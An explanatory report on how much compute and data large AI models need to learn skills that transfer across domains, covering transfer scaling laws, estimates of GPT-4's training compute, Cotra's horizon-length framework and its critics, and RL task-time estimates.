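# How much compute and data large AI models need to learn skills that transfer across domains

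## What transfer means and how GPT-4-scale training is measured

Transfer means that training a model in one domain improves its performance in another. This report concerns large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that developers tune by training on text. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) showed the effect in a smaller model, with 40 million parameters. They trained it on English from web pages, Wikipedia and books, then on 300,000 characters (several thousand lines) of the programming language Python, and tested how well it predicted Python code left out of the training. A model of the same size trained only on Python needed roughly a thousand times as much Python, about 300 million characters, to do equally well.

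Most of the gain came from the English in the text, not from Python scattered through it. The team checked this by mixing in Python as 0.3% of the total, about the amount that would have explained the results of their larger models. If the text had already contained that much Python, adding the same amount again should have doubled the benefit. The benefit rose 4.5 times, so the text had contained much less.

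Transfer matters to forecasters because it lets plentiful data substitute for scarce data. The web supplies trillions of words of general text, while many valuable tasks have too little data to train a large model from scratch. If skills transfer, using more compute to train on general text also improves performance in fields with little data of their own, and forecasters can predict much of that progress from compute alone. Otherwise, progress in each field depends on collecting training data for it.

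### Three ways to measure transfer

The simplest measure is zero-shot performance, or how well a model does a task when given an instruction but no examples. Few-shot tests add worked examples to the prompt, typically 10 to 100 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3. The model's parameters stay fixed in both cases. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

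It is unclear where the extra seven points come from. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one from training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans toward recognition, and treats examples in the prompt as a way to activate knowledge from earlier training. A more basic problem is that text from across the web contains a little of almost every domain, so a good zero-shot score in medicine, for example, may reflect medical text in the training data rather than transfer.

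The third measure, used in the Python experiment, avoids much of this because it has a control group. Researchers train one model on general data and then on the target domain, and train a second model of the same size on the target domain only. They then calculate how much extra target data the second model would need to match the first, which Hernandez and colleagues call the effective data transferred. The other two measures can be roughly converted into this quantity. Hernandez and colleagues estimate that a text-trained model of GPT-3's size, given no Python examples, would perform as well as a model trained on 370 million characters of Python, and that 300 characters of examples in the prompt would multiply that figure by 2.8. The estimate is speculative, as they acknowledge, because it extends their results to models a hundred times larger and datasets 100,000 times smaller than any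 they tested, and assumes that examples in a prompt are worth as much as examples in training.

### What counts as data at each stage of training

Developers train a large model in stages, and "data" means something different in each.

Pre-training comes first and uses the most text. The model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a very large body of text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text in which 16 billion words made 23 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word. Current models train on far more. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a model trained on 9 trillion tokens, of which 70% were English text, 15% text in other languages and 15% computer code.

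Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset from the target domain, naturally measured in examples, such as a question with a good answer. Brown and colleagues wrote that it usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task, which they saw as a serious limit on language models because each new use needs a new dataset. Models can also generate the examples. NVIDIA used only about 20,000 human-annotated items to turn its model into an assistant, and generated over 98% of the data for that stage with other models.

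These two stages are less distinct than their names suggest. For the last trillion tokens of Nemotron's pre-training, NVIDIA mixed in some question-and-answer examples and gave more weight to sources from areas where the model was weak. That makes it harder to tell which domains a "pre-trained" model has never trained on.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters according to its scores. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at the startups that supply them, describe an environment as the software setting in which the model acts, such as a code repository, a copy of a travel website or a spreadsheet program. They describe a task as a goal within that setting plus a grader that scores the attempt. In a code repository, the task might be to fix a bug, and the grader runs the tests to see whether they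 pass.

The data in RL are scored tasks. The algorithm learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones, so it learns nothing from a task that the model always fails or always passes. Some of the people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 tries. How useful a task is therefore depends on how good the model already is, which is one reason nobody can convert RL tasks into tokens at a fixed rate.

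### Counting training compute

Compute, the amount of processing that a training run takes, does have a common unit. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. (The numbers are enormous, so this field writes 2e25 for a 2 followed by 25 zeros.)

A simple rule gives the total for a language model. As Kaplan and colleagues explain, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then works backward through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. With N parameters and D training tokens, then:

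training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Nemotron-4 makes a convenient example, because its developer published both inputs, 340 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.4e11 × 9e12 ≈ 1.8e25 FLOP

The rule is approximate. For DeepMind's Gopher model, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, it gives 5.0e23 FLOP, about an eighth less than the 5.76e23 that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) give in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Researchers also count parameters differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that Kaplan's team left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, while Hoffmann's team counted all parameters. For Nemotron-4, this choice changes the result by only about 3%.

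GPT-4's training compute is harder to estimate because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, training data and compute, citing competition and safety. The usual figure, 2.1e25 FLOP, comes from the research group Epoch AI, which based it on hardware rather than parameter count. The method, described in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, multiplies the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak the run achieved, typically 30–50%. For GPT-4, the hardware and duration figures both come from secondhand reports.

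GPT-4's training compute can also be estimated from leaked details of its design. In July 2023, the analysts Patel and Wong (2023) published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, which drew on many sources and whose details promptly leaked. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Most of those parameters are in 16 blocks, or experts, of 111 billion each, and each token passes through only two of them. Only active parameters count toward compute, so the 6ND rule with two experts (222 billion parameters) gives 1.7e25 FLOP, or somewhat more with the layers that every token uses. Counting all 1.8 trillion parameters would give 1.4e26, which is far too high. The result is close enough to the earlier estimate of 2.1e25 to lend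 it some support, though both calculations may rest on the same leaks.

Epoch AI has cited GPT-4 as an example of its "Speculative" grade for compute estimates, which means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 31 either way. Its list of models above 1e25 FLOP gives GPT-4 the milder label "Low-precision". A factor of 31 seems too pessimistic, since the bottom of that range, about 7e23 FLOP, is only about twice what the 6ND rule gives for GPT-3. Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 model took 40% of GPT-4's compute, and Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least 1e25 FLOP, the figure Inflection announced for the previous version. If both are right, GPT-4 took at least 2.5e25 FLOP. Inflection may also have relied on outside estimates of GPT-4's compute, but an error of a factor of two or three seems much more likely than a factor of thirty.

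Below, "GPT-4 scale" is a unit equal to about 2e25 FLOP. Frontier models have long since passed it. Epoch AI puts Grok-3, which xAI released in 2025, at 4.6e26 FLOP, more than 20 times as much. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, put a single site's capacity at 23 such runs a month. The unit covers only the final training run, not the experiments that lead up to it, which can also take a great deal of compute.

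### Loss and power laws

To measure how more compute improves a model, researchers need a score that works at every scale, and they usually use cross-entropy loss. At each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text, so lower is better. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 at that point, while a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69.

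Loss falls with scale along a power law, meaning that each multiplication of compute by a given factor multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. For language models that divide their compute well between size and data, Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05, which works out as follows:

- 10 times the compute: loss × 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89 of its former value
- 100 times the compute: loss × 100^(−0.05) ≈ 0.79 of its former value

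On that curve, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

Nor can the loss fall to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, therefore add a constant floor, the irreducible loss, and found that a power law plus a floor also fits images, video and mathematics problems. Hoffmann and colleagues split the part above the floor in two:

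L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, the second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little data. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The fit may not hold outside the range of those runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the power law as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

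Still, such curves have predicted well. OpenAI fitted one to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. Specific skills were harder to predict. OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's success rate on short programming problems were mostly right, but they left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

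Transfer between domains is even harder. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web text and tested them on books and Wikipedia. The loss there was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell in step with the loss on web text. However, books and web pages are similar kinds of text. Villalobos (2023) reviewed dozens of papers in *Scaling laws literature review* and concluded that training loss predicts later performance reasonably well when the two tasks are similar. When they are very different, the result depends heavily on the model's design and training settings, and he found no simple law for transfer between arbitrary tasks.

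## The view that general pre-training supplies most of the skill

Some forecasters think a model learns most of what it needs for a task during general pre-training, even when the task looks nothing like predicting text. On this view, the model learns from plentiful, easily collected data, which includes examples of how people plan and how their plans go wrong, and then needs only a little training on the target task. If so, learning a new skill takes little more compute than pre-training, which forecasters know how to estimate. Otherwise, the compute needed depends mainly on how much training the target task itself requires, and for slow tasks the total could be millions of times higher.

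### Why long tasks might need more compute

The factor of millions comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). The report estimates how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its main estimates start from the processing power of the human brain and depend heavily on the "effective horizon length", the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.

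She measures the horizon in subjective seconds. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) describes a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a human does in one second, which for a reader is three or four words. Next-token prediction has a horizon of about a second or less because the right answer arrives immediately, while running a company has a horizon of months or years.

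Cotra assumed that the training data a model needs grows in proportion to the horizon. An artificial case makes this plausible. If someone inserts a blank screen after every frame of a video game, a model has to process twice as many frames to learn the same thing. Her formula is:

training compute = F × H × K·P^α

- F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second.
- H is the horizon length in subjective seconds.
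- K·P^α is the number of data points, each one horizon long, that a model with P parameters needs. K and α are constants that Cotra estimated from theory and from earlier training runs.

She worked through the case of a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds, and a model somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3 billion parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the model needs about 65 billion hour-long sessions:

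3,600 × 1e11 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 2e25 FLOP

That happens to be GPT-4 scale. With a horizon of one second, the same model would need 3,600 times less.

Cotra's central guesses for a transformative model were 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and 3e14 parameters. She was most uncertain about the horizon. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so she split the range into three bands and estimated the compute for each, assuming 2020 algorithms.

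| Horizon | Range | Median compute | GPT-4-scale runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 FLOP | 500,000 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 FLOP | 1.5 billion |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 FLOP | 5 trillion |

Cotra's argument for the long band was that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and the training algorithms of the time were nowhere near that. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while DeepMind's AlphaStar played for 400,000 subjective years. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of text. Cotra guessed that people learn quickly because evolution selected good learners over many generations, each lasting months or years. A training process that searches for a good learner, known as meta-learning, might likewise have to let each candidate learn for months before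 comparing them.

Real training would mix tasks of many lengths, and the compute needed depends on the mix. If short-horizon prediction builds concepts that carry over to everything else, the average horizon stays short. But if 1% of the data must consist of year-long tasks, the average horizon is almost four days, and the long tasks account for nearly all the compute. Cotra also considered a mix in which the shortest tasks take a fixed share of the data, the next shortest take the same share of what is left, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

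Ajeya Cotra gave the short-horizon hypothesis a probability of about 20% and considered the medium-horizon one most likely. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that released her work, she described the quantitative estimates as "very much in flux".

According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the framework correctly predicted the gains from scaling but badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Effective compute (physical compute multiplied by efficiency gains) grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that the framework implied. Astral Codex Ten also argues that the choice of horizon hardly mattered, because the medium band is near the middle of the estimates and exponential growth outweighs the differences.

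Estimates of how much compute a skill takes still differ by a factor of ten million between the short and long bands. At 10.7-fold annual growth, that gap amounts to about seven years, so the point about dates is fair, but it doesn't narrow the compute estimate.

A more basic doubt is whether anyone can measure the horizon of a real task. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that forecasters cannot use horizon length in practice. The formula also leaves out the compute saved by techniques such as curriculum learning, in which a model starts on easier tasks and moves on to harder ones.

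### A few long tasks on top of many short ones

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, thought Cotra had put far too much weight on long horizons. He set out his alternative in *AI Timelines* (2023), a written dialogue with Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. He argued that most of the training could be short-horizon, with only a "cherry on top" of long tasks. He thought that for a model trained on 100 trillion data points of predicting the next moment, 100 million tasks of a million seconds each (about 12 days) would probably be enough, and perhaps fewer.

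That is one long task for every million short data points. The long tasks are so long, however, that they take up as much experience as everything else. If each short data point lasts one second:

- short: 1e14 data points × 1 second = 1e14 seconds
- long: 1e8 tasks × 1e6 seconds = 1e14 seconds

The average horizon is two seconds, so in Cotra's formula the long tasks double the compute, whereas training only on million-second tasks would multiply it by a million. With her brain-sized model, training on the mix of tasks would take 2e30 FLOP, or 100,000 GPT-4-scale runs. Kokotajlo expected a lower total than Cotra, partly because he trusted the comparison with the brain less.

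His ratio was a guess, and he acknowledged that it might take a few years of tinkering to make it work. The cherry is also not small in absolute terms, since 100 million such tasks add up to about three million years of experience. Still, Cotra had moved most of the way toward his view. She now regarded short-horizon language models plus tinkering as the default route to transformative AI, and called this the biggest adjustment in her updated timelines. But neither she nor Erdil expected models to get much better at transfer within a few years.

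One argument for Kokotajlo's view is that prediction gives the training algorithm far more feedback than RL does. In pre-training, every token comes with a right answer, whereas in RL on a long task, the model may produce many thousands of tokens before receiving a single score. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on the longest chains of reasoning yielded less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Longer tasks yield even less per token. The evaluation group METR let OpenAI's o3 model use about 16 million tokens on each task in one of its test suites, and a pass-or-fail score would provide at most one bit for all of them.

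If a model can learn a skill from text at all, it will usually need less compute to learn it that way than from the outcomes of long projects. But the number of bits a model receives doesn't show what those bits are about. A model may not be able to learn from any amount of text whether a particular 12-day project worked in the end.

Another argument is that the long-horizon part of a task may be simple. Cotra, who collected several reasons to expect shorter horizons, imagined a robot that earns a reward only if it walks left for 10,000 steps. Learning to walk is hard, but feedback on each movement comes quickly. Learning to go left takes 10,000 steps of experience per data point, but there is so little to learn that a few data points will do. If N data points have a horizon of 1 step and M have a horizon of 10,000, the average is:

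(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

This stays close to 1 if M is small enough. Kokotajlo's ratio has the same structure, with a million in place of 10,000.

Cotra's example from practice is OpenAI's bot for the game Dota, which beat strong human players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the bot's strategy over the whole game was mediocre and its fast combat made up for that. In a research project or a company, there may be no similar way to make up for mediocre strategy.

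She also thought models might handle long decisions as chains of short steps. People often reach a major decision through explicit reasoning, one small inference at a time. A model that had learned the steps could string many of them together, just as someone who knows the rules for short sums can do long ones. Developers could then train the model to produce the final answer directly.

AI companies concentrate on short tasks when training models. AI Futures Project guesses in *Beyond The Last Horizon* (2025) that training was perhaps 90% next-token prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. The group attributes this to short tasks being quick to run and easy to grade. Playing a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours, and there are not that many video games.

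Companies chose their training mix because it was cheap, so their choice doesn't show that the mix is sufficient. AI Futures Project blames the mix for the trouble that models then had with long tasks. For example, Anthropic's Claude wandered for hours through levels of a Pokémon game that a person could finish in minutes.

### The transfer law

None of these arguments shows how much target-task data pre-training can replace. Hernandez and colleagues made the best measurement available when the debate began, and their experiment with English and Python produced the first formula for estimating that amount.

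They trained one set of models only on Python, a second on 24 billion characters of English and then Python, and a third on an equal mix of text and non-Python code (mainly C, Java and JavaScript) and then Python. Within each set, they varied the model size and the amount of Python, each over about four orders of magnitude.

With a fixed amount of Python data, the models without pre-training soon stopped improving as they got larger, while the pre-trained models kept improving. This is the most important result for the pre-training view because it means that a developer who is short of target data can still improve performance by using a larger pre-trained model.

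The benefit, measured as effective data transferred, follows a power law:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

- D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python.
- D_F is the amount of Python in the fine-tuning dataset, also in characters.
- N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens.
- k, α and β are constants that the team fitted to the results. This α is unrelated to the one in Cotra's formula.

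| Pre-training data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 1.9e4 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 2.1e5 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

Because β is 0.38, a model ten times larger gets about 2.4 times as much benefit from pre-training, as measured by D_T. For a model pre-trained on text, a hundred times as much Python fine-tuning data raises D_T by nearly the same factor. The team read α as a measure of how close the pre-training data is to the target, with a smaller value meaning closer. β was the same for both kinds of pre-training, so they suggested that it depends only on the model's design and the target domain, though two pre-training mixtures and one target are limited evidence for this.

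A model with 1e12 parameters shows what the law implies at a larger scale. Suppose a developer pre-trains it on text and then fine-tunes it on a million characters of Python:

D_T = 1.9e4 × (1e6)^0.18 × (1e12)^0.38
≈ 1.9e4 × 12 × 36,300
≈ 8.3 billion characters

Pre-training has in effect multiplied the Python dataset by 8,300. With a billion characters of Python, the middle factor rises only from 12 to 42, so D_T is about 29 billion and the multiple falls to 29. The same sums for both kinds of pre-training give:

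| Python in fine-tuning | D_T after text | D_T after text and code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million characters | 8.3 billion (8,300 times) | 29 billion (29,000 times) |
| 1 billion characters | 29 billion (29 times) | 56 billion (56 times) |

Pre-training therefore helps most in domains where data is very scarce. Pre-training on other programming languages also helps, though less than the team expected. They estimated that, for a model of GPT-3's size with no Python to train on, this would raise the effective data about elevenfold, from 370 million characters to 4.1 billion.

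These figures for a trillion parameters are extrapolations. Such a model would be hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment, and 29 billion characters is more than the team's entire Python dataset of 22 billion. The law is approximate even within the fitted range. The 40-million-parameter model performed as if it had trained on 300 million characters, but the formula gives 140 million, about half that.

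The law also holds only when target data is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues estimated how much Python code a model of a given size needs to reach 99% of the performance it could reach with unlimited Python code. The law fits when the fine-tuning dataset is at most a tenth of that amount.

Pre-training can hurt performance when there is much more Python than that. Models with a million parameters did better without pre-training once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Some of the small pre-trained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the Python needed to reach the 99% mark. The team called this ossification, because pre-training seemed to have set the parameters in a way that later training could not fully undo. Better training settings might have fixed the problem, and it might not occur in larger models, but the team tested neither possibility.

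The formula omits two things that matter for forecasting. It has no term for the amount of pre-training data, so a developer cannot use it to estimate the benefit of another trillion tokens of text. It also puts no limit on transfer, which implies that a large enough model could make up for any shortage of target data. Later researchers tested other pairs of domains and added a term, the transfer gap, for the need for target data that would remain after unlimited pre-training.

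It is also unclear how far the result applies to the tasks in Cotra's framework. Hernandez and colleagues argued that English and Python are different enough to stand in for distant domains in general. But Python code is full of English in its comments and function names, and they accepted that English and mathematics may be further apart. They measured only how well models predicted code, and did not test RL or tasks with delayed feedback.

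### Applying the law to long tasks

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, applied the law to Cotra's problem anyway in a 2021 forum comment. In *How do scaling laws work for fine-tuning?* (2021), Kokotajlo credited him with the calculation, and Shah referred to it there as his own.

He assumed that a transformative model has 3e14 parameters and needs 1e13 data points, and that the final task's horizon is 1e7 times as long as that of pre-training. He also assumed that the law for text and Python holds unchanged, with long-horizon data points in place of characters. Let M be the compute needed to train the model from scratch on short-horizon data points. Training it from scratch on the final task then takes 1e7 × M, and the question is how far pre-training can reduce that.

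Pre-training hardly helps at the original model size, where the law implies that transfer is worth only about 13% of the 1e13 data points. Shah proposed making the model larger, so that more of its pre-training carries over, and finding the size that minimizes total compute.

1. Make the model c times larger. By Cotra's formula it needs c^0.8 times as much pre-training data, and each data point costs c times as much to process. Pre-training therefore takes c^1.8 × M.
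2. Require transfer to supply nearly all of the 1e13 data points, so that 1e13 = 1.9e4 × D_F^0.18 × (3e14 × c)^0.38. Solving for the long-horizon data that is still needed gives D_F ≈ 7.7e17 × c^(−2.1).
3. Add the cost of training on that data, as a share of the original 1e7 × M. The total is M × (c^1.8 + 7.7e11 × c^(−2.1)).
4. Find the lowest total. It comes at c ≈ 1,163, where pre-training takes 3.3e5 × M and fine-tuning 2.8e5 × M, or about 6e5 × M together.

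The multiplier falls about 16-fold, from 1e7 to 6e5. Shah had already expected pre-training to give a reduction of roughly that size, so his timelines barely changed. That still leaves a need for 2.8e11 long-horizon data points, about 2,800 times the 100 million that Kokotajlo later guessed.

The calculation also leaves out a cost. A model 1,163 times larger takes 1,163 times as much compute on every data point, in fine-tuning as well as in pre-training, but step 3 charges the fine-tuning at the price of the original model. With the missing factor of c, the total becomes:

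M × (c^1.8 + 7.7e11 × c^(−1.1))

The lowest value is now about 4.6e7 × M, at c ≈ 10,600. This is more than four times the value for training from scratch, so on these assumptions enlarging the model saves nothing.

This result is weak evidence against the pre-training view because it depends heavily on the constants. Shah had little confidence in the calculation. He saw no reason why the constants for Python should apply to a transformative task, and warned that other values could change the conclusion completely. He also doubted that the law would hold for a model as large as his optimum, which has 3.5e17 parameters, more than a hundred million times as many as any model Hernandez and colleagues trained.

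Their second set of constants supports his warning. With k = 2.1e5 and α = 0.096, the values for pre-training on text and code, the corrected total falls to about 4e6 × M at c ≈ 3,500. Pre-training then saves a factor of 2.5, and the model needs about 420 million long-horizon data points, only four times Kokotajlo's figure. A somewhat closer match between the pre-training data and the target is therefore enough to turn a loss into a saving and make his ratio nearly achievable. Nobody had measured k or α for tasks that last for days.

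Researchers had reported that a pre-trained model could learn quite different tasks, even ones involving data other than text, when they adjusted only 0.1% of its parameters. Kokotajlo wondered whether fine-tuning therefore needed only as much data as training a model a thousand times smaller. Shah thought that was roughly right but would not change the forecasts much, because the developer still has to do the pre-training and the models in question were not very strong. He guessed that they performed no better than models several orders of magnitude smaller that were trained from scratch. If so, a developer who fine-tunes this way has to pre-train a much larger model to get the same result.

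## The view that training across thousands of tasks is needed

A model has to attempt tasks to learn skills that text does not teach, and labs have used RL on far fewer kinds of task than the web has kinds of text. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) think this narrow range of tasks is why skills learned through RL transfer poorly. They predict that training across thousands of varied environments will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. They also estimate how much task-time this will take, which is the time a human would need to do the tasks that a model trains on.

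Their company, Mechanize, builds RL environments and sells them to leading AI labs, so it profits if labs accept the argument. But the estimate uses public figures, so outsiders can check it.

### The comparison with GPT-3

Barnett and colleagues say that GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, often beat models fine-tuned for a single task. They think reinforcement learning (RL) is still at the stage before GPT-3. Labs take a pre-trained model and train it on narrow tasks in specialized environments, and its new skills deteriorate quickly outside them. Scale and variety solved this problem for language models, so Barnett and colleagues expect them to solve it for RL too.

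Older reinforcement learning systems were narrow. The philosopher Toby Ord, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recalls that DeepMind hoped its Atari system would use what it learned in one game to help with others, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. DeepMind's Go program was far better than any human at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. These cases support the claim that narrow training produces narrow skills, but not the claim that more varied training produces broader ones, since adding a second Atari game usually hindered learning. These systems also weren't pre-trained on text, so they may be a poor guide to language models.

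The comparison between GPT-3 and RL training is weakest on the source of variety. Almost all the variety GPT-3 needed was already available in text, because people had written about nearly everything, whereas someone has to build each RL environment and its grader. GPT-3 was also much larger than earlier models, so its success doesn't show how much variety contributed. Only experiments that change the number of environments and hold everything else fixed can separate the effect of variety from that of model size.

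Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) disputes that there will be a sudden jump. AI has improved fairly steadily, through many advances that each seemed huge to the people working on them. Labs were probably already buying better environments in late 2024 and 2025, so those purchases contributed to the trend, and further ones may only continue it. By the article's count, one or two advances in 20 years have clearly broken the trend: deep learning at scale and possibly large-scale generative pre-training.

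This objection is about speed and doesn't dispute the need for breadth. Redwood Research also expects better environments to drive a substantial part of progress. Labs have since moved in the direction Barnett and colleagues predicted, and Barber and Denain describe environments as central to how frontier labs now train models. This shows that labs want more tasks, but it doesn't show that the extra tasks have improved transfer.

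### Existing software as a source of tasks

Barnett and colleagues compare building RL tasks by hand to writing an entire pre-training corpus from scratch. Their alternative, replication training, turns existing software into tasks. The model gets a detailed specification of a program and has to write its own version. The attempt succeeds only if the new program behaves exactly like the original.

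The tasks would start with simple command-line tools, such as those that implement obscure encryption algorithms, and move on to websites, professional software and games. The largest could be the size of projects that take people a month. Software, like text, is plentiful online, and the original program provides the standard for correctness.

The tasks are meant to exercise skills that models often lacked in 2025. To reproduce a 10,000-line encryption tool, a model must read long instructions accurately, follow them without error, and notice and recover from its earlier mistakes. It must also keep going when something breaks, instead of settling for a program that looks good enough.

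Barnett and colleagues concede that good tests take substantial engineering effort to write and that exact replication is an artificial exercise, although programmers do something similar when they rewrite an old system or move software to a new platform. They doubt that the method would automate all work, because a model could become an excellent programmer and still be bad at high-level management or at planning outside software. They present replication training as a step toward some later method.

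The last concession matters most for transfer because replication training could supply a great many tasks, including very long ones, but all from one domain. A model might learn persistence and careful reading only for code, even though they sound like general skills. Replication training mostly offers breadth within software, rather than the breadth across fields that the GPT-3 comparison requires.

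### The task-time estimate

The estimate starts from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Barnett and colleagues write that DeepSeek trained it on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. They allow a human five minutes for each:

600,000 × 5 minutes = 3 million minutes ≈ 6 years

These are years of nonstop work, and a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 25 of them. For comparison, Barnett and colleagues estimate that people would need tens of thousands of years to write GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. That seems right. At 1.4 tokens per word, the total is about 214 billion words, or 20,000 years of nonstop writing at 20 words a minute. (Cotra's figure of 3,000 years for GPT-3 was lower because it assumed reading speed.)

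They estimate that R1's RL used 6e23 FLOP. To match frontier pre-training in mid-2025, they multiply this by 1,000, to 6e26 FLOP. If task-time grows in proportion, training needs about 6,000 years of task-time. They consider 10,000 years the right order of magnitude and compare it to the work that went into Windows Server 2008 or the game GTA V. If the figures for those projects count ordinary working years, as such figures usually do, the training tasks would contain as much work as several such projects.

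Barnett and colleagues did not give a figure for GPT-4 scale. The middle row below is a new calculation that applies their ratio to 2e25 FLOP, about 33 times their estimate of R1's RL compute.

| RL compute | Multiple of R1 | Task-time | Five-minute problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6e23 FLOP (R1) | 1 | 6 years | 600,000 |
| 2e25 FLOP (GPT-4 scale) | 33 | 200 years | 20 million |
| 6e26 FLOP | 1,000 | 6,000 years | 600 million |

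If an hour of human work takes the same compute in a long task as in a short one, the 200 years could also consist of about 10,000 projects of one working month each. Either way, the total is a tiny fraction of the three million years of long tasks in Kokotajlo's proposal.

The ratio holds only if developers use the same number of epochs, or passes through the whole set of problems, as they did for R1, and the same number of attempts at each problem per pass. Doubling either would halve the number of problems needed to use the same amount of compute. Barnett and colleagues name both assumptions and say there is little data on how either will change. The ratio also assumes a fixed model size and attempt length. A larger model uses more compute on every attempt, so it would use up the same amount of compute on fewer problems.

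Both starting figures turn out to be wrong. The compute figure matches one that Erdil had worked out for Epoch AI in early 2025:

8,000 steps × 1,024 problems × 64 attempts × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion active parameters × 8 FLOP ≈ 6e23 FLOP

The last factor is 8 instead of the usual 6 because generating long texts takes a lot of compute with R1's design. DeepSeek had not said how many problems and attempts it used per step, so Erdil took both numbers from the company's earlier work and called them the biggest source of uncertainty.

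These estimates were much too high. DeepSeek's revised paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports 10,400 steps of 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. That makes 5.3 million attempts, about a hundredth of the 524 million in Erdil's calculation. Longer attempts make up for part of the difference, but this stage took 101,000 GPU-hours, which limits how much compute it could have used. At the chip speed that Epoch AI assumed, 1.5e15 FLOP per second, the chips could have done at most 5.5e23 FLOP with no idle time. At the 23% of peak speed that Epoch AI calculated for DeepSeek's pre-training, they would have done 1.3e23 FLOP.

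The figure of 600,000 problems seems to come from a different stage of training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek collected about 600,000 worked solutions for supervised fine-tuning. For RL, the paper lists about 80,000 reasoning problems, only 26,000 of them in mathematics. Its step count and figure of 1.6 epochs imply about 208,000 problems, still far fewer than 600,000.

The two errors partly cancel, because overstating the compute raises the estimated compute per problem, while overstating the number of problems lowers it. How much they cancel depends on how long the attempts were and how efficiently the chips ran, and the estimate of 200 years could be more than ten times too low.

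### How much a model can learn from one score

Even with enough tasks, RL may be a slow way to learn from them, since each pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit. In pre-training, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs at most about 16 bits to learn which token came next. Once it has learned to predict text fairly well, the next token is less of a surprise, and Ord's article puts the information gained at about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. The gap therefore grows with the length of the attempt:

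| Tokens in one attempt | Most that RL can provide | Pre-training on as many tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 3,000 bits | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 bit | 30,000 bits | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 1 bit | 3 million bits | 3 million |

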